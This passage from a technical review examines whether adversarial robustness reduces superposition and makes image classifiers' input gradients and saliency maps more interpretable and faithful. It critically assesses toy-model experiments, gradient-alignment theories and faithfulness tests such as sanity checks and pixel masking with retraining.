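In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making models drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. To test this, Elimadi used the same toy model but multiplied the values of 30 "robust" features by 6 and those of the other 70 "non-robust" features by 0.2. A feature counted as dropped if the length of its direction fell below 0.01. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 features labelled non-robust at all four sparsities tested, while the standard model dropped none at the two highest sparsities.

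This outcome is partly built into the data. At a sparsity of 0.9, a typical input contains three large features with values between 5.4 and 6, and seven small ones with values between 0.18 and 0.2. The input has a length of roughly 9.5, so an attack limited to 10 percent of that length can reach nearly 1. That is about five times the largest value of a small feature, but only about a sixth of a large one. The model can protect the large features by filtering out small readings, but this does not protect the small features, which never exceed 0.2.

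The small features also have almost no effect on the model's loss. The loss depends on squared errors, so leaving out a feature that is 30 times smaller raises it 900 times less. Dropping all 70 small features raises the loss less than a tenth as much as dropping a single large one. Non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, are useful for the task until someone attacks them. A fairer test would make some features easy to attack but just as important to the loss as the others. The original model of Elhage and colleagues would allow this, since its loss weights each feature by importance.

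Elimadi also ran the experiment without dividing the features into groups, and the result does not fit the proposed explanation well. All 100 features had the same distribution, so none was less robust by design, but the adversarially trained model still dropped more of them than the standard model did. A simpler explanation for both experiments is that each additional feature in a crowded layer gives an attacker another way to cause errors, so a model trained under attack keeps only the features whose usefulness outweighs the added vulnerability. If some features are tiny, it drops those first.

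The range of conditions was also narrow. Elimadi chose the four sparsities, from 0.78 to 0.90, because the adversarially trained model consistently dropped more features in that range. At 0.7 and below, both models dropped most features, and at 0.98 and above, both kept all of them.

The paper's figures for interference are less reliable than its counts of dropped features. They appear to show that dropped features overlapped with others more harmfully than kept ones did. However, the printed formula uses WWᵀ, a 20 × 20 matrix that compares hidden units, whereas the overlaps between the 100 features are in WᵀW. This may be only a misprint, but Elimadi also normalised W first. If that means scaling every direction to length 1, the negligible remnant of a dropped feature would look like a full-sized overlap.

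### Predicting individual attacks

Stevinson and colleagues used a toy classifier to test whether overlaps determine which attacks work. Each input contains some evidence for each of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions and then computes a score for each class. Unlike with photographs, the researchers can recalculate the correct label after an attack. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct label.

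Stevinson and colleagues compared the attacks that projected gradient descent found with the theoretically best direction, Wᵀ(w_B − w_A), using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random directions scored about 0. This agreement is not very surprising, because in a linear network the gradient of the difference between the two scores is exactly the predicted direction. Square Attack is a more demanding test because it uses only the network's scores, not its gradients. Its attacks had a similarity of 0.55 in the largest model, which is weaker but still far from random.

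The overlaps also explain when an attack designed for one network works on another. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points on three types of data:

- When the evidence for each class was independent, the networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred.
- When classes came in pairs whose evidence tended to appear together, 33 percent transferred.
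- When the data gave the classes a circular order, with neighbours often appearing together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98 percent transferred.

Interference does the most harm between features that often occur together, so training tends to reduce the overlap between them. Strong correlations in the data can therefore determine the whole arrangement of features, up to rotation. Networks with equally crowded layers may share nearly all their weaknesses or almost none, depending on which features overlap and how.

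When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network gave each class a direction at right angles to the others, and 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack. Stevinson and colleagues also varied the number of classes for two fixed layer widths, and measured accuracy under attack:

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
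|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy falls as more classes share a dimension. The wider layer is more robust, except when there is only one class per dimension. The errors in that case may be consistent with the finding of no successful attacks, because a perturbation can change which class really has the most evidence.

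This is good evidence that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable. But as Shi and colleagues point out, the test without superposition changes the width of the layer relative to the number of classes. It does not show how to store the same number of features safely in a layer too narrow for them. Removing the vulnerability this way would require a wider layer or fewer features.

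### Vulnerability without superposition

Stevinson and colleagues' image experiments give a reason to doubt that reducing superposition is always enough. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, to classify CIFAR-10 images. Just before the output, they inserted a layer with 2 to 10 dimensions for the 10 classes. With 2 dimensions, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the classes it was not aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". With 10 dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16.

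The attacks worked about as well in the wide version as in the narrow one. Average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 with 2 dimensions to 0.12 with 10, but accuracy under attack only rose from 11.5 to 13.8 percent. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from about 58 to 89 percent, so the extra dimensions did help with the task. The overlaps in the final layer therefore shaped the attacks but did not determine whether they succeeded. Superposition in earlier layers might still have made these networks vulnerable, but this experiment did not measure it. It is also possible that attacks exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and that this weakness was not superposition.

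Theory provides clearer counterexamples. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, for example, standard training produces a vulnerable network even though the features do not overlap.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, prove a similar result for data that form k clusters. The cluster centers are at right angles, and each of the two classes contains about half of the clusters. A network with one neuron for each cluster would be very robust, but gradient descent instead makes each neuron's weights roughly the average of all the centers in one class. This works on ordinary inputs because every member of the class is close to one of the centers. But an attacker can subtract a little of every center, and these small changes add up in the neuron's activation. Up to constant factors, the attack needs a perturbation only 1/√k as long as the one needed against the most robust network, or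 a tenth as long for 100 clusters.

Each neuron in the averaging network responds to many clusters, even though the network has room to keep them separate. This mixing is not superposition, so reducing superposition could not fix it. Li, Pan and colleagues prove that if the network is trained with labels for the individual clusters rather than only the two classes, it learns separate features and becomes about as robust as possible. In this case, robustness and readable features improve together, and the network doesn't give up any features.

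### Separate features, readable neurons and lost capability

The toy results on superposition concern directions and imply little about neurons, because the basic model behaves the same when all the directions are rotated together. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained models with ten features of differing importance and five neurons. When each feature was present in at least half of the inputs, every neuron represented a single feature, and the model ignored the less important features. When each was present in 4 percent of inputs or fewer, every feature corresponded to a pair of neurons, and all the neurons were polysemantic. This suggests that reducing superposition could also make neurons more readable. However, Elhage and colleagues ran their attacks on the model without the hidden ReLU. They also selected the best of 1,000 trained models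 at each sparsity, so typical training may produce less orderly neurons.

The robust toy models also represent fewer features than the standard ones, which may be the only reason they look simpler. The toy experiments compare models with the same data and layer width, but showing that robustness itself helps interpretability would require comparing models that reconstruct ordinary inputs equally well.

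Adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features in larger networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates this number from the activations of sparse autoencoders. It reports that adversarial training reduced the number when the task was demanding relative to the network's capacity, but could increase it when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity. The toy models of Gorton and Lewis represent 100 features in 20 dimensions, which resembles the case of scarce capacity, so their results may not carry over to networks with spare capacity.

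## How robust and standard image classifiers differ in their gradients

For real image classifiers, researchers have mostly compared robust and standard networks by their input gradients rather than by overlaps between features. The gradients of robust networks tend to follow the visible structure of an image, while those of standard networks look like noise. Several training methods produce this difference, some with hardly any loss of accuracy, but it shrinks again when networks are trained to be too robust. Researchers have proposed several explanations, each covering part of the effect.

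### The first comparisons

Tsipras and colleagues trained standard and robust classifiers on the handwritten digits of MNIST, CIFAR-10, and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as "dog" and "bird". They displayed the gradient of the loss as a picture after only clipping extreme values and rescaling the rest. Edges were visible in the robust networks' pictures. Previously, producing anything similar from a standard network had required additional techniques.

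They then followed the gradient much further than an attacker normally would. They had trained one robust network on Restricted ImageNet with an ℓ2 limit of 1, but now allowed changes of up to 40. With the standard network, the altered photograph looked like the original with noise added, while with the robust network it often looked like a member of another class. This also eases a common worry that a defended network may seem robust only because its gradients are useless for finding attacks, since the robust network's gradients did lead to other classes.

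In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) looked inside the network, at the activations R(x) of the last layer before the output. They took a starting image x₁ and a target image x₂, and searched for a change δ that would give the starting image the target's activations:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\rVert_2$$

Engstrom and colleagues ran this search on standard and robust versions of the image classifier ResNet-50, using Restricted ImageNet and the full ImageNet. In the standard network, the search usually ended at an image that still looked like x₁, even though its last-layer activations nearly matched those of x₂. In the robust network, the result resembled x₂, even when the search started from random noise or x₂ came from a class the network had never seen. When they limited the length of δ, they could match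 x₂'s activations in the robust network only when the limit was far larger than the one used in training.

The same method can show what a single neuron responds to. Researchers start with a photograph or noise and change the pixels to raise the neuron's activation as much as possible. In standard networks this usually gives meaningless patterns, so researchers add image priors, extra rules that favor natural-looking pictures. They may apply random shifts and rotations during the search or smooth the result. But a viewer then can't tell how much of the picture comes from the network and how much from the rules. Engstrom and colleagues needed no priors for the robust network. The search produced recognizable patterns, and the pattern for a given neuron was the same across different starting images. They could also add stripes to a photograph by raising the activation of one neuron.

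This is better evidence of interpretability than a readable gradient of the output, because it concerns individual neurons. But unrelated things may also activate a neuron that responds strongly to a particular picture. Engstrom and colleagues checked the patterns against the test images that activated the neurons most, but they show this comparison for only two randomly chosen neurons. They also judged the pictures by eye, as Tsipras and colleagues had. In 2020, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues wrote that the greater readability of robust networks still needed to be confirmed, although much research already relied on it.

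### What later work added

Later comparisons have mostly confirmed the difference in gradients. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026) examines face classifiers and finds that the gradients of more robust networks generally have more recognizable structure. The gradients of adversarially trained networks traced the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of the face. This is a privacy risk, because model inversion attacks use such gradients to reconstruct the faces that a network learned from. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on this property of robust networks to find counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the classifier to decide differently.

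However, a network can have readable gradients at photographs and still represent a class very differently from a person. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies a network's perceptual manifold, the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to a class. It compares the main directions of variation in this set with those in natural images. For standard networks, the agreement was no better than chance, and for the most robust ones it was only slightly better. Robust networks may therefore still confidently classify a vast range of inputs that look nothing like photographs. This is compatible with the earlier findings because a gradient describes a network's behavior only near one image.

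### How much robustness it takes

Adversarial training is not the only way to get readable gradients. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) tested randomized smoothing, which replaces a network f by its average output over many noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[f(x+v)]$$

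A small change to x barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so the average changes little. One can guarantee, with high probability, that no change below a certain length alters the prediction. Kaur and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs, estimating each gradient from 20 noisy copies. When they changed photographs to raise the score of a chosen class, features of that class appeared, as they do with adversarially trained networks. With σ = 1, the changes tended to form one coherent object, while with σ = 0.25, parts of the object were scattered over the picture.

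Kaur and colleagues took this as evidence that readable gradients are a general property of robust classifiers. But the gradient of a smoothed network is the average of the original network's gradients at noisy copies of the input. Researchers already used this average, called SmoothGrad, to clean up the saliency maps of standard networks, so some of the improvement may come from the averaging rather than from what the network learned. There is also evidence that the training matters. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) derives a gradient-alignment objective from the loss that smoothed networks minimise. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) reports less noisy saliency maps on CIFAR-10 for a robust network trained to preserve information about its input rather than to classify it.

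A network does not have to be very robust to have readable gradients. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with four different ℓ∞ limits:

| Limit in training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack, ε = 4/255 | Accuracy under attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (standard) | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
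| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

The gradients followed the image in all four adversarially trained networks. One of these, trained with a limit of 1/255, was as accurate as the standard network but failed under nearly all strong attacks. By this meaning of interpretability, a network can become more interpretable with almost no loss of accuracy, and most of the improvement seems to come with the first small amount of robustness.

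More robustness can even make a network worse at locating objects. Aggarwal and colleagues also used networks trained on photographs of birds to estimate where the bird was in each picture. Given the correct species, the standard network's estimate overlapped sufficiently with the true position for 60 percent of the pictures. This rose to 78 percent with the smallest training limit, then fell to 75 percent at twice that limit and 70 percent at four times. Accuracy at naming the species fell throughout, from 81 to 70 percent.

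### Distance to the decision boundary

The simplest explanation for readable gradients comes from linear classifiers. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues consider a classifier that computes the score x·z and predicts one class if it is positive and the other if it is negative. The gradient of the score is z at every image. The shortest way to the decision boundary, where the score is zero, runs along z, and its length is

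$$\rho(x)=\frac{|x\cdot z|}{\lVert z\rVert}=\lVert x\rVert\,|\cos\theta|$$

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient. The distance ρ measures how robust the classifier is at x. As the length of the image is fixed, the distance can only grow if the gradient points more nearly along the image (or directly away from it). A robust linear classifier must therefore have a gradient that resembles its inputs.

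The effect is small for attacks of realistic size, though. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 values. If they are centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.25, the image has a length of about 97. With the boundary at a distance of 3, cos θ is about 0.03, so the angle between the gradient and the image is about 88 degrees. This alignment is about 12 times that of a typical random direction, but it hardly explains why a viewer can recognize a dog in the gradient.

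Neural networks also deviate from the formula because of their biases, the constants that each neuron adds to its input. For a ReLU network, the score is exactly x·g plus a sum of bias terms, where g is the gradient at x. Let g now be the gradient of the difference between the score of the predicted class and that of its closest rival, and β the contribution of the biases to that difference. Etmann and colleagues show that

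$$\tilde\rho(x)\le\frac{|x\cdot g|}{\lVert g\rVert}+\frac{|\beta|}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

where ρ̃ is an estimate of the distance to the boundary that treats the network as linear around x. The first term on the right is the alignment between the image and the gradient. When the bias term is small, a large distance requires a large alignment. When it is large, the network can be robust without any alignment.

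To test this, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and seven versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, varying the strength of a penalty on large gradients, which makes networks more robust. The median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary on both datasets, although it levelled off on MNIST. For individual images, alignment and distance were closely correlated on MNIST but not correlated on ImageNet. Etmann and colleagues attribute the lack of correlation to how far ImageNet classifiers are from linear. The share of the bound due to alignment rose from below 0.55 to almost 0.85 as the ImageNet networks became more robust, so the penalty seems to have made them closer to linear.

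Alignment with the pixels is also an imperfect measure of readability. Adding a constant to every pixel value changes the alignment, and a gradient that copied the whole photograph would score highest without showing which parts mattered.

### Robustness away from natural images

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, start from the fact that photographs take up a tiny part of the space of possible images. Turning a dog's head slightly gives another plausible photograph, but changing pixels at random gives speckle. They assume that natural images lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. At each image, any small change u can then be split into a part along the surface and a part u_off at right angles to it. For small random changes, the network's output f changes by about ∇f·u, so

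$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2]}{\mathbb{E}\,[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2]}\approx\frac{\lVert\nabla f_{\text{off}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}$$

where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient at right angles to the surface. If the gradient has length 3 along the surface and length 1 away from it, both ratios are 1/10. A network is therefore relatively insensitive to changes that lead away from natural images exactly when its gradient lies nearly along the surface, and so looks like a difference between two natural images.

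This result is close to a restatement. The more substantial claim is that robust training makes networks insensitive in this way even though it penalises sensitivity in all directions equally. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a classifier needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell a cat from a dog, so reducing it there raises the loss on the training data. Reducing it away from the surface does not, because no training images lie there. Training should therefore remove the off-surface sensitivity first, though they do not prove this for neural networks.

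Suppose each image can be divided into a signal, such as the animal, and a distractor, such as a background that is independent of the label. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier, which outputs the true probability of each class, then has zero gradient on the distractor. They conjecture that a gradient is perceptually aligned exactly when it is confined to the signal. Many datasets do not allow such a division. If cows usually stand on grass, the grass is part of the signal, and with many varied classes, almost everything in the picture may be part of the signal.

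In the experiments, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, randomized smoothing or adversarial training, each at many strengths. They estimated the surface of natural images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. To measure alignment, they compared each gradient with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator from which one can calculate how to change a picture so that it becomes more probable. With all three methods, networks went through three stages as the strength increased:

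- With weak robust training, the networks were accurate but remained more sensitive to changes away from the surface than along it, and their gradients looked noisy.
- With moderate training, the sensitivity away from the surface fell while the sensitivity along it stayed about the same. The networks were still accurate, and their gradients were the most similar to the diffusion model's.
- With excessive training, the sensitivity along the surface fell as well. Accuracy dropped steeply and the gradients became less similar again.

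The decline in the last stage follows from the theory. Once a network no longer responds to anything that doesn't separate the classes, it can become more robust only by responding less to the features that do. Srinivas and colleagues found the same decline on small ImageNet images. This decline may also explain why the birds became harder to locate with stronger training.

Their measure of alignment has weaknesses. It uses another network's activations to judge similarity, a method researchers had validated on ordinary pictures rather than gradients. The diffusion model also covers the whole image, so a gradient that traced an irrelevant background could still score well. A smaller experiment avoids both problems. Srinivas and colleagues added the letter "A" to MNIST images as a distractor, then put noise on either the digit or the letter. Both the standard and robust networks were less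 sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust network.

### The shape of the boundary

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) gives an explanation that does not depend on what natural images are like. It proposes that an explanation of a classifier should describe the nearest decision boundary, because that is where the prediction changes. A linear classifier's gradient always does this, because it is normal (at right angles) to the boundary. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, so its boundary has many flat segments. The gradient at an image depends only on the piece containing the image. If the nearest boundary segment lies in another piece, the gradient may be normal to the extension of some segment that the image would never reach.

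Gradients are more informative if they change slowly from one point to the next. Suppose that around the image x, the gradient g changes by at most λ per unit of distance. Let x′ be the nearest point on the boundary and n the normal there. Then

$$\lVert n-g(x)\rVert\le\lambda\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Robust training tends to make networks smoother, which lowers λ, but it also moves the decision boundary further away, which raises the other factor. The bound therefore does not determine whether robust networks do better.

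Wang and colleagues measured the difference between the gradient at an image and the gradient at the nearest boundary point they could find. Over 1,500 ImageNet photographs, the difference averaged 8.48 for a standard ResNet-50, 1.61 for one trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and 0.41 for one trained with an ℓ2 limit of 3. The smaller values do not necessarily mean that the robust networks' gradients agree better in direction, because Wang and colleagues did not scale the gradients to a common length (two vectors of length 1 can differ by at most 2). Robust networks usually have much shorter gradients, which by itself reduces the difference.

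The results for locating objects are also mixed. In the standard network, 47 percent of the attribution in the saliency map fell inside the box that marks the object, compared with 60 percent in the ℓ2-trained one. The overlap between the box and the pixels with positive attribution was 0.33 for both networks. When Wang and colleagues averaged the gradients between the image and the nearest point on the decision boundary, the share inside the box rose to 54 percent in the standard network and 74 percent in the robust one. A plain gradient thus misses some information about what a standard network responds to, but better methods did not close the gap between the two networks.

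### Sparse saliency maps

Some robust networks also have sparse saliency maps, in which most pixels have an attribution close to zero. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani and colleagues (2018) studied integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a blank image to the actual one and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. They proved that adversarial training with ℓ∞-bounded perturbations tends to make these attributions sparse in one-layer networks, and found the same in deeper networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

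The linear case shows why. Let the score be w·x + b and the label y be +1 or −1. An attacker who can change every pixel by ε shifts each one in the direction that hurts most, so the worst-case margin is

$$y\,(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

Suppose the average product of a pixel's value and the label is 0.02, and ε is 0.03. Each unit of weight on that pixel then adds 0.02 to the average margin, but an ℓ∞ attack subtracts 0.03, so the best weight is zero. With an ℓ2 limit, the attack instead subtracts ε times the length of the weight vector w. Adding a very small weight hardly changes that length if other weights are already nonzero, so weak pixels keep small weights and the gradient map does not become sparse.

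Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend this to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They consider what happens as the number of training images and the number of neurons grow without limit, while ε and the strength of weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) shrink to zero. Among all classifiers with the lowest possible loss on the true distribution, training then selects one that minimises

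$$\int\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1\,d\mu(x)+\alpha\,[f]$$

The integral is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, averaged over the data. [f] measures how large a network's weights must be to represent f, and α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to ε. Penalties on sums of absolute values tend to produce solutions with many zeros, so this one favors sparse gradients. Because the selection is among equally good classifiers, sparsity need not reduce accuracy when ε is small.

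The theorem has strict conditions. It assumes two classes, a positive and finite α, and an ε that shrinks slowly compared with the growth of the data and the network. With a million images and a million neurons, for example, ε and the weight decay could both be 0.01. The training objective is a variant of adversarial training that matches the usual one only for certain losses. The data must also have a positive density throughout the input space. Srinivas and colleagues instead assume that images lie on a thin surface, so the two theories do not literally apply to the same data.

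Experiments with deeper networks agree with the prediction. On CIFAR-10, Lunk and colleagues found that even a small ε made the gradients of a ResNet-18 much smaller and sparser, with about the same accuracy as standard training. Counting the values below a fixed threshold can mislead, because shrinking the whole gradient also puts more values below it. But Hoyer sparsity, which doesn't depend on the gradient's overall size, also rose with ε. As the linear argument predicts, it did not rise with more weight decay or with ℓ2 adversarial training.

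Sparsity therefore probably doesn't explain why robust gradients are readable. Engstrom and colleagues obtained their recognizable patterns from networks trained with an ℓ2 limit, and Wang and colleagues obtained their most object-centered maps from such networks too. A sparse map is shorter to describe, but a person may not be able to interpret its few bright pixels.

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) defines a short explanation more strictly, as a small set of pixels that, when held fixed, provably guarantees the prediction however the other pixels change within a limit. An adversarially trained MNIST network tended to have smaller such explanations than a standard one. This follows almost directly from robustness, since if a network's prediction withstands changes to more pixels, fewer need to be held fixed.

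### What a readable gradient leaves out

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter the gradients of a standard classifier arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the image to every class score changes each score's gradient but not the predicted probabilities. The paper describes robust classifiers as resistant to such manipulation because the attacks used in training depend on the gradient. But adding a shared function also leaves the loss under attack unchanged, so adversarial training cannot prevent it. The gradient of the loss, or of the difference between two scores, is safer to use because this change does not affect it.

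Even a well-chosen gradient measures only how the output responds to small changes. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence for "dog" from the ears, the snout and the tail, and its score stops rising once there is enough. When all three are clearly visible, a slight change to one ear has no effect. The saliency map will be dark there, although the ear contributed to the prediction. Robust training may make this more common, since it penalizes responses to small changes.

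The input gradient also depends only on which output the network gives for each input, not on how the network computes it. For example, rotating the feature directions in a linear layer can make its neurons polysemantic, but if the next layer undoes the rotation, the input gradient stays the same for every image.

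## Whether the explanations are faithful and help people

A saliency map can look convincing but be incorrect, or be correct but not useful. There is strong evidence that people find the explanations from robust networks more appealing, and fairly good evidence that these networks' input gradients are better at identifying the pixels that matter. There is almost no evidence that the explanations help people make better decisions.

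Researchers call an explanation plausible if it persuades people, and faithful if it matches what the network computes. Nobody can directly observe why a network produces an output, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that different proxies may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and describes validating them as an open problem.

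### Why appearance is weak evidence

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that knowledge should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced an ImageNet classifier's weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output layer down to the input. The plain gradient changed, and so did the maps from GradCAM, which scores regions of the image by how strongly the last convolutional layer's response to them affects the class score. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it carries the gradient back through each ReLU, gave practically the same map for the fully random network as for the trained one.

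In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95 percent of them. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its label, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

In the integrated gradients maps, a viewer could still make out a bird after several steps of randomisation, although the signs of the attributions were no longer related to the original ones. Because the method multiplies the averaged gradient by the image, the map of a white digit on a black background is zero outside the digit, whatever the gradient is.

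Even a plain gradient can show edges that the network never learned to detect. Adebayo and colleagues considered a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform region the same ones are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, different ones are active, so the edge appears in the gradient map even if the filter is random.

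This weakens but does not refute the early evidence on robust networks, which consisted largely of gradients with visible edges. Most comparisons used the plain gradient, which passed both tests, and kept the architecture the same, so the difference between the maps must come from training. But passing the tests cannot establish that a robust network relies on the edges in its gradient.

The outcome of such tests also depends on the data. If a picture contains a single object, two very different networks may both correctly respond to it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. On these tasks, guided backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did. A method that fails the original test is therefore suspect but may still be useful.

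### Masking pixels and retraining

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with large gradients are in fact more informative than pixels with small ones. They ranked the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's score. Then they made two versions of the dataset. One kept only the top k percent of pixels in each image and set the rest to zero, and the other kept only the bottom k percent. They trained a new network on each version and compared the accuracies:

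$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}(\text{top } k)-\text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

If the new networks reach 70 percent accuracy with the top tenth of the pixels and 50 percent with the bottom tenth, the score is 20 points. A random ranking scores zero on average. Retraining is necessary because masked images look so unlike the original network's training images that it might fail on them for that reason alone.

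The gradients of standard networks did badly. On photographs of house numbers, a small standard network scored above zero, but on Fashion-MNIST a similar one did no better than a random ranking. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever k was below 40 percent, meaning the pixels the gradient ranked lowest were more useful for recognising the image than the ones it ranked highest. Robust networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and stronger adversarial training raised them further. On the house numbers, with a tenth of the pixels kept, robust networks beat standard ones by roughly 10 to 30 points.

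One objection is that the shape of the mask may reveal the label. If a gradient traces the outline of a shoe, the positions of the remaining pixels suggest a shoe even if their values are meaningless. Comparing top with bottom pixels partly addresses this. At k = 50 percent the two masks are exact complements, so their shapes carry the same information, and the small robust networks still scored above zero. A more serious limitation is that the test measures how much a new network can learn about the label from the pixels, not whether the original network used them. If a picture contains two equally good cues and the original network uses only one, a faithful map should highlight only that one, but it would not score higher on the test for doing so.

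Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image a network had to use. Each image has two blocks. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines that carries no information. The digit is above the pattern in half of the images and below it in the rest. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99 percent accuracy, and blanking out the uninformative block almost never changed a prediction. Yet the gradients of the standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the robust networks highlighted only the digit.

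When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the standard networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. They concluded that a standard network's gradient highlights where the evidence lies in other images as well as in the current one, and called this feature leakage. They also proved that it can occur in an idealised network with one hidden layer of unlimited width. In a simple version of their setting, each input has ten values. One of the first five equals the label, +1 or −1, and the rest are zero. A standard network trained on this task had equally large gradients at all five positions where the label could appear.

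A short calculation suggests why adversarial training helps here. A network can solve the task by adding the first five values, which gives it the same gradient at each. But an attacker who may change every value by 0.35 can shift this sum by 1.75, more than enough to reverse its sign. A network that ignores any value smaller than 0.5 is safe, because the true signal stays above 0.65 and the false ones below 0.35. Its gradient is zero at the four empty positions, since small changes there have no effect. Shah and colleagues found this pattern in a network trained against attacks of 0.35.

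The standard network's gradient is correct as a derivative, since changing an empty position would change the output. But it is misleading when treated as a list of the pixels that determined this prediction. Robust training makes that common interpretation more accurate.

### Other saliency methods and other measures

The advantage of robust networks depends on the method that produces the map. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, applied nine attribution methods to 12 ImageNet classifiers. They checked whether the brightest pixel fell inside the box that people had drawn around the main object, and how well a box derived from the map matched that box. Robust networks did significantly better with the three gradient-based methods, but there was no significant difference with GradCAM and similar methods, or with methods that hide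 parts of the image and measure the change in score. GradCAM was also among the best methods overall, so a noisy gradient map may come from the method as much as from the network, and someone with a standard network can often get a good map by switching methods.

Robust and standard networks ranked in opposite orders on two popular measures of faithfulness. Deletion removes pixels from an image, starting with those the explanation map ranks as most important, and tracks the probability of the class, which should fall quickly. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly. Robust networks scored better on Deletion with all types of explanation methods, while standard networks scored better on Insertion. Nourelahi and colleagues traced this to a difference in the networks' confidence. On images that both classified correctly, the average probability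 of the predicted class was 0.89 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the robust one. Lower probabilities improve the Deletion score and worsen the Insertion score, regardless of the map's quality.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) used a measure that replaces removed pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings, so that the altered images look less unnatural. Higher scores mean that removing the top-ranked pixels does more damage. For the plain gradient, robust and standard networks scored almost the same: 0.21 against 0.22 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.23 against 0.20 on CIFAR-10, and 0.13 each on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With integrated gradients, robust networks did better on CIFAR-10 (0.49 against 0.42) and ImageNette (0.40 against 0.33). This measure is applied to the original network rather than a retrained one, and it suggests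 a smaller advantage for robust networks than the retraining test does.

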